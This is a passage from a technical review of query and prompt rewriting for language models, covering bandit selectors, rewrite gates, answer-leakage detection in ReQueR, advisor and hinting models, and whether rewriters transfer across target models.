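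The learners' excess is never more than about 0.10, which is the most that a bonus defined elsewhere in the paper can add. One of the paper's measures includes this bonus in the reward to encourage exploration. The bonus is 0.1 times the variety of a learner's choices, where variety is 0 for a method that always makes the same choice and 1 for one that has used all five kinds equally. The scores reported as accuracy seem to be average rewards that include this bonus, which a fixed rule can never earn.

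Subtracting the excess leaves Thompson sampling with the features at about 0.67, slightly below the 0.681 for no rewriting. Picking one of the five kinds of rewrite at random would average 0.660. If this reading is right, the features raised the score by only about 0.01 over random choice, and leaving every query unchanged would have scored higher. Because even a small bonus turns a tie into a win, the same bonus could also explain why the best learner beat no rewriting on 87.5 percent of queries, while no fixed rule did so on more than about half.

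Cho and colleagues notice that their learners have higher regret than some fixed rules, and attribute this to early experiments that add regret but lead to higher final accuracy. That could explain why early and late results differ, but not how a learner without the features beats the best fixed rule at any stage.

The features might help so little because they shift the reward by about the same amount whichever rewrite is used. In the same paper, questions with a verifiable answer earned about 17 points more than others under all five kinds of rewrite, and ambiguous questions earned 15 to 18 points less. Such features predict whether the target will struggle, but they don't help in choosing a rewrite. A better chooser could have earned more, since a perfect one would have averaged about 0.825, the sum of the reward and regret for no rewriting, although that figure includes some lucky answers.

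### Why the learners left ordinary questions alone

For these experiments, Cho and colleagues selected test questions that GPT-4o answered correctly as written, then made five rewordings of each and kept the question if one to three of them led to wrong answers. They gave the learners one of the rewordings rather than the original. QueryBandits therefore had to repair questions that an earlier rewording might have damaged, and even the reported 0.766 is well below what the original wording would have scored.

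When the researchers used the unaltered questions and added the option of not rewriting, the learners that used the features mostly settled on that option. The researchers attribute this to memorisation. The test sets are public and have probably been in the training data of many models, so the exact wording of a question may lead GPT-4o to reproduce a memorised answer. In the first version of the paper, *QueryBandits for Hallucination Mitigation* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2025), they call this a "potentially pernicious form of prompt memorization".

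This is plausible, but the learners might have done the same without any memorisation. Exam writers usually try to make their questions clear, and rewriting can't improve the score on a question that the target already answers correctly. Testing with new, carefully written questions would distinguish the explanations, because GPT-4o couldn't have memorised them.

In the main experiments, the learners had to rewrite every query, so those results apply only to the choice of how to rewrite. Qi and colleagues' multilingual rewriter can also leave a query unchanged, which lets it keep a question in its original language where a fixed rule would translate it.

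### Predicting which queries to leave alone

A gate is a rule that decides whether to send a query to the rewriter. Kotte trained a simple one to predict whether a rewrite would lower the search score. Its inputs were the change in the query's length, the share of new words and the change in how many of the query's words appeared in the relevant documents. A real system wouldn't know the relevant documents in advance, so the gate had an advantage in this test that it wouldn't have in practice.

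Even so, the gate was weak. Given one query that rewriting had harmed and one that it hadn't, the gate rated the harmed one as riskier 59 percent of the time, where guessing would manage 50. The resulting search scores, for one of the search programs, were:

| Dataset | Never rewrite | Always rewrite | Trained gate | Rewrite only TREC-COVID | Perfect choice for each query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
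| FiQA | 0.500 | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.530 |
| SciFact | 0.656 | 0.655 | 0.653 | 0.656 | 0.689 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.513 | 0.559 | 0.537 | 0.559 | 0.594 |
| Average | 0.556 | 0.554 | 0.563 | 0.572 | 0.604 |

The gate avoided nearly all the harm from rewriting on FiQA, but its scores were not significantly better than those from never rewriting. Rewriting every query in one dataset and none in the other two did better, although Kotte could choose that policy only after seeing the results.

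Always choosing the better of the original query and a single rewrite from an untrained rewriter would add 3 points on FiQA and nearly 5 on average. Better rewrites, or several candidates per query, would raise this ceiling. But choosing well adds little when the rewrites are seldom much better than the original.

Other gates predict whether the target will fail. Watson, Cho and Srishankar (2025), in *Is There No Such Thing as a Bad Question?*, reworded 369,837 queries and collected a model's answers to all the versions. They then trained a classifier to predict from a query alone whether the model would make up an answer. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 76.0 percent. A system could rewrite only the queries that the classifier flags, but a rewrite is unlikely to help if the target doesn't know the answer.

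*When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026) uses the stability of the target's own answers to decide whether to take a vote among them or rewrite the question. It also sorts rewrites of mathematical problems by their effects. Successful rewrites often spelled out a condition that the target had overlooked. Rewriting did not reliably fix arithmetic slips or badly formatted answers. Shortening a problem too much could remove a needed quantity and turn a right answer into a wrong one. A prompt that kept the original phrasing did less harm.

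A gate can also be worth using just to save computation. *Your Dense Retriever is Secretly an Expeditious Reasoner* (2025) describes a search system that sends only difficult queries to a full language-model rewriter and uses a computationally lighter approximation for the rest. Its results matched or exceeded those from fully rewriting every query.

For task-level rewriting, developers can test the finished instruction to decide whether to use it. In *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026), a structured search for better prompts did not significantly improve accuracy on frontier reasoning models, and a less constrained search sometimes ended with a prompt that scored only 0.13. A check before deployment caught these low-scoring prompts. A search that could write prompts freely gained 14 points for GPT-6 on financial analysis, where the structured search had found no gain.

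### Which changes suit which tasks

Choosing whether and how to rewrite a query requires knowing which kinds of change help with which kinds of question. The most detailed evidence comes from Gong and Wen's *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), a study of task-level optimisers, which are programs that repeatedly revise a standing instruction. Its main analysis covers 2,095 pairs of prompts from before and after a revision. For each pair, Gong and Wen recorded what the revision changed and how the target model's accuracy changed.

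They compared revisions that contained a given kind of change with revisions that didn't, after adjusting for differences such as the length of the earlier prompt. Four patterns held up after they corrected for the number of comparisons:

| Change to the prompt | Type of task | Difference in accuracy gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions about how to respond, such as "make sure to" | Arithmetic | −10.3 |
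| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 |
| Redundant or irrelevant material | Step-by-step symbol tasks | −6.0 |
| Requests to monitor one's own reasoning | Step-by-step symbol tasks | +6.2 |

The second result makes sense if brevity keeps the target from writing out its working. The first result is less reliable. The targets already solved 97 percent of the arithmetic problems on average, so revisions could lower accuracy much more than they could raise it. The effect was also concentrated in one of the two arithmetic sets, where the unadjusted difference was 27.7 points, compared with 1.9 in the other.

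Gong and Wen describe these results only as associations, because an optimiser often makes several changes at once and tends to add instructions after a prompt has failed. The third result is also hard to reconcile with another of their measurements. On the same step-by-step tasks, prompts that grew longer gained 9.7 points more than prompts that didn't, so if the harm is real, it must come from the content of the extra words rather than their number. GPT-4o classified which material was redundant, and its ratings of the prompts matched simple counts of their features in only 7 of the 19 comparisons where the researchers expected agreement.

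## When the rewriter supplies the reasoning or the knowledge

A rewriter can solve part of a problem while rewording it, as Qi and colleagues' rewriter sometimes did despite instructions not to. A better answer may then owe as much to the rewriter as to the target. With the Mother Teresa question, a rewriter could give four different amounts of help:

| What the rewriter does | Possible rewrite | What is left for the target |
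|---|---|---|
| Rewords the question | "Counting January as 1, is the number of Mother Teresa's birth month even?" | Recall the month, number it and check whether the number is even |
| Breaks it into steps | "Name Mother Teresa's birth month, give its number, then say whether the number is even." | Carry out each step |
| Adds a fact | "Mother Teresa was born in August. Is that month's number even?" | Number the month and check it |
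| States the answer | "August, Mother Teresa's birth month, is month 8, an even number. Was her birth month even?" | Repeat the answer |

If the target answers the first rewrite correctly, it either knew the month already or guessed it. This is elicitation, getting a model to show an ability or knowledge it already has. In the last two rewrites, the rewriter adds something the target may have lacked. The second is a mixed case, because the target does every step but the rewriter chose the steps. Answer leakage occurs when a rewrite contains the answer, or so much of the solution that the target has little left to do.

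### ReQueR and its pool of targets

Zhou and colleagues released ReQueR (Reinforcement Query Refinement) in April 2026 and present it as a way to unlock reasoning that the target model already has. The rewriter is Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. After a supervised warm-up, it trains by GRPO on 2,048 problems, half from GSM8K and half from MATH, a harder set of competition problems. It rewrites each problem eight times, and a target model answers all eight versions.

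ReQueR changes the target model to avoid groups in which all eight rewrites succeed or all eight fail, since these give GRPO no training signal. Its pool of targets contains Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and each problem starts with the middle one. If all eight rewrites fail, the problem goes to a stronger target the next time it comes up, and if all eight succeed, it goes to a weaker one. Removing this mechanism lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points, depending on the target and the test.

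Once a target model can reliably solve a problem, the rewriter has to get a weaker model to solve it too. Zhou and colleagues intend this because it should make the rewrites more explicit. But the rewriter can make a problem explicit enough for a very weak model by solving part of it.

### A penalty for giving the answer away

The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 1 if the rewrite seems to leak the answer. To detect leaks, a judge model measures how predictable the correct answer y\* is after a query q:

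PPL(y\* | q) = exp( −(1/L) · ln P(y\* | q) )

P is the probability that the judge gives to the answer, and L is the number of tokens in it. PPL stands for perplexity. For an answer of one token, it is simply 1 divided by the probability, so a perplexity of 1 means certainty and a perplexity of 10 means a one-in-ten chance. The penalty applies if

PPL(y\* | x) / PPL(y\* | x′) > 5

In other words, the rewrite may make the answer up to five times as predictable per token, but no more.

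One of the paper's examples asks how many real roots an equation has, and the answer is 7. After the original question, the answer's perplexity is 35.81, a probability of about 3 percent. If the rewrite includes "It can be shown that the answer is seven", the perplexity falls to 1.10, or about 91 percent. The ratio is 32.6, so the penalty applies. It also applies to a rewrite saying that the answer equals 2³ − 1, which has a ratio of 17.5, whereas a search for the digit 7 would miss both rewrites.

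The ratio also avoids false alarms on easy questions. Rewording "What is 1+1?" as a request for the sum of 1 and 1 gives a ratio of only 1.17. But the ratio can miss a rewrite that gives away the answer if perplexity starts low. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so if it starts at 5 or less, the ratio can't exceed 5. A judge that gives "yes" a 50 percent chance on the Mother Teresa question starts at a perplexity of 2, so even a rewrite that states the answer would have a ratio of at most 2 and go unpunished. This matters less for ReQueR's training problems, which mostly have numerical answers, than it would for yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions.

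Intermediate steps are a bigger problem because the judge estimates the probability of the answer coming directly after the query, without any working. If a rewrite includes half of a long calculation, the answer can be much easier to work out but still hard to guess immediately.

Some of the published rewrites contain steps of the solution. For a problem about summing the multiples of 3 between 100 and 200, the rewrite describes a series "starting at 102, ending at 198, with a common difference of 3". The rewriter has found the first and last terms, so the target model only has to count the terms and add them up. Another rewrite supplies the repeating pattern of the powers of the imaginary unit i, which the user never mentioned. Others only reword the problem, such as one that removes a shop assistant named Daniel from a problem about television prices.

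The rewriter also reasons about the query before rewriting it, in a passage that the target doesn't receive. It may well solve the problem there, even though it is instructed to rewrite the question without answering it.

### What the penalty changed

Zhou and colleagues tested the detector on rewrites into which they had inserted leaks. With a threshold of 4, it caught 87 percent of the leaks, and 97 percent of its alarms were correct. With a threshold of 10, it caught only half. They chose 5 as the best balance, but the choice hardly affected final accuracy, which averaged between 66.7 and 67.6 percent for rewriters trained with thresholds from 2 to 7.

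Training without any penalty lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 2.2 points on two mathematics tests with three target models. Accuracy on held-out problems rose early in training and then declined. This is probably because the rewriter never sees the correct answer, so it can leak only an answer it has worked out itself, and a wrong one may mislead the target.

Discouraging the rewriter from stating answers outright made the system slightly better, which suggests that most of the gain does not come from stating them. The result is weaker evidence about partial solutions, because many of them are not penalized.

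### Why weak targets gain most

The table shows average accuracy for some of the targets on seven tests, six in mathematics and one in graduate-level science. The last column is the gain divided by the target's original error rate. Only the two smallest Qwen3 models in the table were used in the training.

| Target | Original queries (%) | ReQueR (%) | Gain (points) | Net share of errors removed (%) |
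|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 18.6 | 22.5 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 31.8 | 39.0 | 7.2 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.3 | 38.7 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.5 | 52.9 | 4.4 | 8.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.1 | 57.4 | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 60.4 | 63.6 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0 | 64.8 | 1.7 | 4.7 |

Weak target models mostly gain more points than strong ones. On the elicitation view, weak models have abilities that awkward wording keeps them from using, while strong models can handle the same wording without a rewrite. On the other view, the rewriter contributes its own ability. It is nearly seven times the size of Qwen3-0.6B, so it can contribute a lot to that target.

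Weak targets gained more partly because they had more errors to fix. Most targets' gains were similar as a share of their errors, but DeepSeek-MoE gained little despite having the most room to improve, so a target evidently needs some ability of its own to use a rewrite. Qwen3-8B, a stronger relative of the rewriter, gained least of all, which fits the idea that the rewriter lends its ability to the target.

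The gain for Llama-3.1-70B may not come from elicitation, even though the rewriter, Qwen3-4B, is a much smaller model. The Llama model is older, and Qwen3-8B beat it by nine points on the original queries. Qwen3-4B, which reasons before it writes, may also be better than the 70B model at some of these problems.

Zhou and colleagues also classified the failures on one test, MATH-500. In 85.2 percent of them, the target failed despite a sound rewrite, which supports their view that a rewriter can't create reasoning ability that a target lacks. But analyzing failures can't show how much of the reasoning the rewriter supplied in the successes. Targets wrote 5 to 17 percent less when answering the rewrites, which could mean either that the questions were clearer or that the rewriter had already done some of the steps. Testing the rewriter alone on the same questions would help to distinguish between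 these explanations.

### How much wording alone can add

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, come closest to separating these kinds of help. They generated several rewrites of each MATH-500 problem and credited the target, a small Qwen3 model, with its result on the best one. The apparent 20-point gain came entirely from rewrites that included the rewriter's unfinished reasoning, which contained the answer. When they excluded every rewrite containing a solution or an answer, the best possible gain was about 2 points. Allowing a short hint about strategy raised it to between 8.5 and 10.5 points.

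Even the 2 points may include some lucky answers. ReQueR raised Qwen3-1.7B from 64.2 to 77.6 percent on the same test. If Yang and colleagues' ceiling applied there, most of that gain would have to come from hints and from steps the rewriter had already finished. The ceiling may not apply, because Yang and colleagues ran their main experiments with the target's "thinking" mode on, which leaves less for a rewriter to improve. Zhou and colleagues turned it off for ReQueR.

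Yang and colleagues trained a rewriter that improved results by only about one point, a gain that chance could explain. A later version lowered accuracy on a competition test from 45.8 to 26.7 percent. These results are weak evidence against trained rewriters in general, because the reward measured agreement with a stronger teacher model, and rewrites that scored well on it tended to produce worse answers (a rank correlation of −0.41).

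At the opposite extreme, they gave the target a full worked solution. Accuracy rose from 25 to 75 percent on 13 problems that the target had solved occasionally but less than half the time, and reached only 17.5 percent on 57 problems that it had never solved. Some of those reference solutions may have been faulty, but apparently even a complete solution doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

### Other ways to find a leak

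The simplest leak detectors look for copied text. Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026), in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, needed one because their system fills in incomplete questions. The model that writes the prompt can consult a reference answer, which stands in for what the user knows but left out. Their measure is

λ = |(P ∩ A) \ Q| / |A \ Q|

where P, A and Q are the sets of six-character sequences in the prompt, the reference answer and the original query, and the backslash means "without". It gives the share of the answer's new material that reappears in the prompt. If the answer contains 200 sequences that the query doesn't, and 50 of them appear in the prompt, λ is 0.25. The researchers reject prompts above a limit between 0.2 and 0.45, depending on the task.

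A prompt can reveal the answer and still have a low λ if it rephrases the answer or gives only the conclusion of a long solution, since "42" alone shares almost no text with the derivation. Richter and colleagues therefore also reject prompts with phrases such as "The final answer is 42". They also had another model try to reconstruct the reference answer from the prompt. It did about as well with their prompts as with complete statements of the same questions, so the prompts did not seem to give away more of the answer than the full questions did.

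What counts as a leak depends on the purpose. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes hints that deliberately keep most of the reasoning from a correct solution. They stop just before the last step and are searched to make sure they don't contain the answer. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is stricter and rejects any hint that reveals a key intermediate computation. That rule might well exclude ReQueR's rewrite about the multiples of 3.

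*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tests how much small models' own reasoning adds once they have part of a stronger model's. The small models received between 20 and 80 percent of the stronger model's reasoning and had to answer immediately. Two of them did as well this way as when they could continue reasoning, so their own reasoning had added nothing. The same test could be used on rewriters. If the target model could answer hard problems immediately from the rewritten query but not from the original, the rewriter had probably done most of the reasoning.

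### Hints that leave the answer to the target

The strongest case for elicitation comes from questions about photographs. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to write a short hint for each multiple-choice question. The model uses the hint to direct the target where to look, and must contrast two plausible readings without choosing between them. For training examples, the researchers gave GPT-5 the correct answers, had it write hints, and kept those that led the target to answer correctly. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 when a hint corrected a wrong answer and −1 when it made a right answer wrong.

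On 1,145 questions, the hints raised Claude 4.5 Haiku's score from 78.3 to 84.3 percent, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's from 82.9 to 90.6, and GPT-5 Nano's from 84.4 to 88.1. With hints, all three models scored higher than the hint writer does when it answers the questions itself (77.6 percent).

Three checks make leakage an unlikely explanation. The researchers read 100 hints and found none that gave away the answer. Targets given the question, the options and the hint scored 24 to 44 points lower without the photograph than with it. When the hint writer's own answer was wrong, its hint did not make the target more likely to choose that answer.

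They also trained the same small model to write out reasoning instead of a hint. The targets then scored 76.3, 85.3 and 85.8 percent, all well below their scores with hints. Supplying more of the reasoning helped less here, perhaps because the targets reasoned better than the small model and only needed to look in the right place. Hints written for a different photograph brought no gain, so the benefit of hints does not come from a general reminder to look carefully.

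### Advice beside the question

Advisor Models, the system in *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), leaves the user's query unchanged and adds advice next to it, so the advisor can't drop part of the question. The advisor is a small open model trained by GRPO with a reward based on the target model's final output, so it can add whatever raises that reward.

In one of their tests, the target has to calculate the tax that a person owes. It receives the complete filing instructions and drafts an answer, the advisor comments on the draft, and the target revises it. GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.8 percent alone, 52.0 percent with an untrained advisor and 76.8 percent with a trained one. The target evidently abandoned some correct answers because of poor advice. The trained advisor also raised GPT-5.2's score from 67.2 to 85.6 percent. The paper's abstract gives this 18.4-point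 gain as a 27.4 percent improvement over the starting score.

The test had only 25 problems, so a 12-point gain is three problems. All the tax scores are multiples of 0.8, which suggests that they average five runs. Repeated runs reduce the luck in individual answers but not in the choice of problems. The filing instructions were already in the prompt, so the advisor didn't need to supply the rules. It may have learned which mistakes to look for or redone some of the calculations, but we can't tell which from the accuracy figures.

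The evidence that an advisor can supply knowledge is clearer in translation from Kalamang, a language with very little written material. The target receives a sentence and translations of similar fragments, and the score, chrF, measures how closely its English matches a reference translation. An expert human scored 51.6. Asawa and colleagues trained the advisor with GPT-4o mini on 200 sentences, then tried it with other targets on the same 50 test sentences:

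| Target | Without advice | With trained advisor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 45.8 | 12.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 40.2 | 45.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 1.6 |

The targets start 13 points apart and end within 3 points. We would expect this if the advisor had learned a limited amount of Kalamang during training and passed it on to each target. According to Asawa and colleagues, GPT-5 gained little because it already had most of that knowledge. An untrained advisor barely improved GPT-4o mini's score (33.2), so the knowledge must have come from training. Part of the gain may come from style, since chrF also rewards phrasing that resembles the reference translations.

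For someone who needs a Kalamang sentence translated, correct knowledge added by the advisor is as useful as knowledge elicited from the target. But the 12.7 points are not evidence that GPT-4o mini had a latent ability to translate Kalamang, and they are a poor guide to what the same advice would do for a target that is already better at the language. Adding knowledge is also risky because the target may be unable to detect the advisor's mistakes in a language it handles poorly.

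In one personalisation test, the trained advisor almost wrote the answer for the target model, GPT-4o mini. The target had to write reviews for named users whose preferred lengths were not in the prompt. For Matei, who liked ten-word reviews, the advisor recommended 8 to 10 words and gave the example "Frankenstein is a well-crafted horror book that is easy to read." The target could copy it. This works well for satisfying Matei, and "leakage" seems the wrong word for it, but it is no evidence of the target's ability to write reviews.

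Advice can also help without adding much knowledge. On software repairs, the trained advisor reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's average number of steps from 19.1 to 14.4, while the share of problems solved stayed at 61.2 percent. In one example, the advice was to search the code for a particular word first. Presumably Gemini could already run such a search and the advice only prompted it to do so.

By contrast, an advisor based on Qwen2.5-7B did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's performance on MATH-500. Asawa and colleagues conclude that an advisor needs something to learn that the target doesn't already know. The result also suggests that clearer guidance isn't enough to bring out hidden mathematical ability, though it may reflect this particular advisor, which could not rewrite the problem itself, as ReQueR can.

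### Instructions that spell out the method

A task-level rewriter can supply the method for answering a question but not the answer itself, because it writes its instruction before the question arrives. Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026), in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to write instructions for the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave the rewriter worked examples with correct answers, along with written criticism of earlier instructions, and told it to extract specialised facts from the examples and put them in the prompt.

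Accuracy rose sharply on two logic tasks. On Dyck Languages, where the model must find the first mistake in a step-by-step check of whether a string of brackets is properly nested, it rose from 63.3 to 91.3 percent. On Web of Lies, where the model must work out who is telling the truth, it rose from 52.5 to 90.1 percent. Each test had fewer than 50 questions, but gains this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

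The starting instruction for the bracket task already described the correct procedure, which is to keep a stack of open brackets and remove each one when its partner appears. Training added a warning to distrust the steps in the question and read every character from the original string, which is general advice for checking someone else's work. It also added a rule for matching characters to steps, for example that the first character usually belongs to step 3. This rule depends on how this test numbers its steps and would be useless elsewhere.

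Gemini 2.5 Flash still had to trace every string itself, so the result shows that it could carry out the procedure, but not that it would have found the procedure unaided. The same instruction raised the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro from 72.5 to 80.0 percent. Flash-Lite, the weakest of the three, rose only from 42.5 to 47.5 percent, about two questions on a test of this size. ReQueR's largest gain, by contrast, was on the smallest model in its pool. A rewrite of a single problem can do some of the steps for a weak target, whereas a general instruction leaves all of them to the target.

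## Does a rewriter work with a different target model?

Transfer, the use of a rewriter with a target model it wasn't trained with, can test what the rewriter has learned. A rewriter that has learned to write clearer questions should also help the new model, but the gain should shrink or vanish if it has learned what works specifically for its original target.

Successful transfer rules out only one explanation for a rewriter's gains, that it learned a habit peculiar to the original target. The rewriter may instead rely on habits that related models share, since developers train them on much of the same web text and then towards similar kinds of answers. It may also supply knowledge that helps many targets, as the Kalamang advisor did, or draw the long answers a judge prefers. Failed transfer doesn't prove that the rewriter learned a habit peculiar to the original target, because the new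 target may have already understood the user's question without rewriting, or may be unable to answer it in any wording.

The Fudan refiner, Chen and colleagues' question rewriter, mRewriter-R1 and ReQueR all raised scores for at least some target models that were not used in their training. This is weaker evidence that the rewrites are clearly written than it seems, as two older systems show.

### The odd language of an early rewriter

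*Ask the Right Questions* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2017) trained a rewriter on clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The target was BiDAF, a small network that picks its answer out of Google search snippets. The rewriter began as a translation system trained on United Nations documents. The researchers then trained it on paraphrased questions, so that it "translated" English into English, and finally used reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the overlap between BiDAF's answer and the correct answer to the original clue.

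One clue describes the count who influenced Gandhi and wrote *War and Peace*. The dataset removes capitals and small words, leaving "gandhi deeply influenced count wrote war peace". Before reinforcement learning, the rewriter turned this into "Who influenced count wrote war?" Afterwards it produced "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?"

The same group examined this language in a later paper, *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2018). They found that 99.8 percent of the rewrites began with "What is name", perhaps because nearly every answer is a name of some kind. The rewriter also repeated informative words and reduced words to simpler forms, as search engines have done for decades. Sometimes it invented words, such as "densey" for "dense". The researchers' only explanation for these was that BiDAF reads words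 letter by letter.

The strange questions worked better than the fluent ones. The table shows F1, the overlap with the correct answer, on the test clues:

| Questions sent to BiDAF | One question | Best of 20, chosen by a trained selector |
|---|---|---|
| Original clue | 34.6 | – |
| Rewrites before reinforcement learning | 31.0 | 42.9 |
| Rewrites after reinforcement learning | 36.8 | 45.6 |

Most of the full system's 11-point gain came from asking 20 times and choosing among the answers, since ordinary paraphrases with a selector already reached 42.9. A single learned rewrite added only 2.2 points. During the same training, the rewriter's score on a separate paraphrase test fell from 11.4 to 8.6.

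The fluent rewrites may have done badly for two reasons. BiDAF had been trained on the stripped clues, so complete questions were unlike its training data. The paraphraser also dropped words, including "gandhi" in the example above. Reinforcement learning partly taught it to keep the words that identify the answer.

Repeating rare words would probably help any program that searches for passages similar to the question, while "densey" could help only one that processes words letter by letter. Buck and colleagues tested the rewriter only with BiDAF, so their results can't show how much each kind of habit contributed to the gain.

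### Unreadable prompts that transferred

Deng, Wang and colleagues found in *RLPrompt* (2022) that nonsensical prompts can also work on models that weren't used to produce them. Their task-level system learns two or five tokens to place beside every input, and the tokens don't have to make sense. To classify a film review, the system gives the target model the review, the learned tokens and a blank, then checks whether "great" or "terrible" is more probable in the blank.

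With a prompt of five learned tokens, RoBERTa-large classified 92.5 percent of reviews correctly, compared with 82.8 percent with a human-written prompt. For a related task, rewriting sentences to change their sentiment, one learned prompt was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". When the researchers restricted the system to fluent text, it produced prompts such as "I love my life (", and the score for preserving the sentence's content fell from 72.1 to 52.4.

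They also trained two-token prompts on seven models, three from the RoBERTa family and four from the GPT-2 family, and tried each prompt on all seven. Some of the accuracies on film reviews were:

| Model used to train the prompt | On that model (%) | On RoBERTa-large (%) | On GPT-2-small (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 88.2 | 89.9 | 75.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.7 | 90.7 | 75.9 |
| GPT-2-small | 80.5 | 86.7 | 80.5 |
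| GPT-2-large | 88.1 | 87.8 | 69.6 |

(The caption of the paper's transfer chart swaps its two axes, but the axis labels fit the discussion in the text.)

Across the grid, accuracy averaged 82.9 percent with a model's own prompt and 76.4 percent with another model's. Guessing would give 50 percent, so prompts from other models kept about four-fifths of the advantage over guessing. On RoBERTa-large, four of the six prompts from other models beat the human-written one. Prompts from large models did poorly on small ones. GPT-2-large's prompt fell from 88.1 percent on its own model to 69.6 on GPT-2-small, but this overstates the loss from switching models because GPT-2-small reached only 80.5 with its own prompt.

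Clarity can hardly explain this, because most of these prompts mean nothing to a reader. The models must have responded to prompts in some similar ways, even though RoBERTa fills in blanks and GPT-2 continues text from left to right. In *S2LPP*, Cheng, Li and colleagues found that models of different sizes also tended to do best with the same ordinary question templates, so a small model could be used to choose templates for a large one.

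Readable prompts may still transfer better. *DP-OPT* (2023) reports a 6.9 percent loss of accuracy when prompts tuned through one model's internal representation of words were moved to another model. Prompts that a language model wrote in ordinary text stayed competitive on a larger model and on a closed one. Most current rewriters start from a fluent language model, and many use a KL penalty to stay close to it, which probably discourages the habits most specific to one target.

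### Different search programs, different styles

The clearest case for target-specific rewriting comes from search. In *Understanding the Behaviors of Environment-aware Information Retrieval*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train rewriters against several retrievers, which are programs that find documents for a query. The reward was nDCG@10, the ranking score that Kotte also used.

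BM25 matches words and gives more weight to rare ones. Its rewriter learned to reduce questions to keywords, so "who does dwyane wade play for right now?" became roughly "Dwyane Wade current team". Contriever compares meanings and was trained on pairs of passages from the same Wikipedia article. Its rewriter learned to write text that resembles the document being sought. For "Who wrote God's Plan?" it wrote an encyclopedia-style paragraph about the song that names Drake as the writer, which leaks the answer by the standards of the previous section.

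| Retriever | Style that worked | Original questions | Best rewriter, one search |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Keywords | 45.0 | 56.9 |
| Contriever | Imitation document | 45.5 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | Question | 61.5 | 64.1 |

The rewriters' instructions suggested some of this. The best rewriter for Contriever had instructions to write an imitation document. The best one for BM25 was free to explore, but its instructions mentioned keywords as an example. A larger rewriter, with 14 billion parameters, found that short statements can suit Contriever, which the researchers hadn't expected. On one query, "Can someone be both white and Latino?" scored 0.542 and "Being white and Latino" scored 0.965.

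Yuan and colleagues conclude that a strategy learned for one retriever generally doesn't transfer to another. They base this on the distance between the successful queries for each pair of retrievers, which was often above 20 for wording and mostly below 2 for meaning. But they calculated the two distances with different formulas and different representations of the text, so the numbers can't be compared directly. They also don't report what happens when a rewriter trained for one retriever writes queries for another.

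The conclusion is still plausible for BM25 and Contriever, which work so differently that neither three keywords nor a full paragraph is likely to suit both. It applies less to chat models, because developers train nearly all of them to follow ordinary written requests.

The rewriter for Contriever did work on new documents, raising the average score on 14 other collections from 28.84 to 34.98. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same Contriever-specific instructions but no training, lowered the average from 28.84 to 27.40. The instructions alone were evidently not enough, and the gain came from training with the retriever itself.

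### QueryAligner and the missing swap

*QueryAligner*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, extends the idea to language models that answer questions. Its premise is that each model has its own preferred vocabulary, grammar and style, and that a rewriter should translate users' questions into them.

To build each training example, the researchers take a real question and some passages likely to contain the answer, and have a language model write five questions that the passages could answer. They assume these questions reflect the model's own phrasing, and use the one closest in meaning to the real question as the example rewrite. A modified version of BART, a small text-to-text model, learns to imitate these examples. The researchers then train it further by reinforcement learning with a variant of TRPO, the forerunner of PPO. The reward is the sum of four scores: similarity to the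 original question, the language model's preference, retention of key names and relations, and correctness of the answer.

With GPT-4o-mini answering from retrieved documents, accuracy on three sets of questions was:

| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 50.69 | 77.17 | 93.82 |
| Rephrase and Respond | 53.69 | 81.44 | 95.31 |
| QueryAligner "w/o CoT" | 53.11 | 80.13 | 93.60 |
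| QueryAligner | 54.83 | 82.57 | 95.44 |

QueryAligner beats a one-line request to rephrase by about one point on the first two sets and by almost nothing on the third, and the paper gives no margins of error. The lead disappears in the variant marked "w/o CoT". The paper doesn't define this label, but CoT usually stands for chain of thought, which means having the model reason step by step. If it does here, the lead depends on the added reasoning, and the learned phrasing alone does slightly worse than a simple rephrase.

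There is little evidence that different target models prefer different wordings. QueryAligner raised accuracy on Natural Questions by 2.78 points for GPT-4o-mini and 3.77 points for Llama-2-13b, which shows that both models can benefit from rewriting but not that they need different wordings. A language model rated the rewrites 4.42 out of 5, but the paper reports no rating for the original questions. The rewrites were also much more predictable to GPT-2 than the originals, with perplexity falling from 328 to 114. GPT-2 was not one of the targets, so this result, if anything, suggests that the rewrites use fluent wording that suits many models.

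A direct test would swap the rewriters. Take two targets, A and B, train a rewriter for each, and let S(A, B) be the score of target B with the rewriter trained on A. The advantage of a matched pair is then

M = ½ · [ S(A, A) + S(B, B) − S(A, B) − S(B, A) ]

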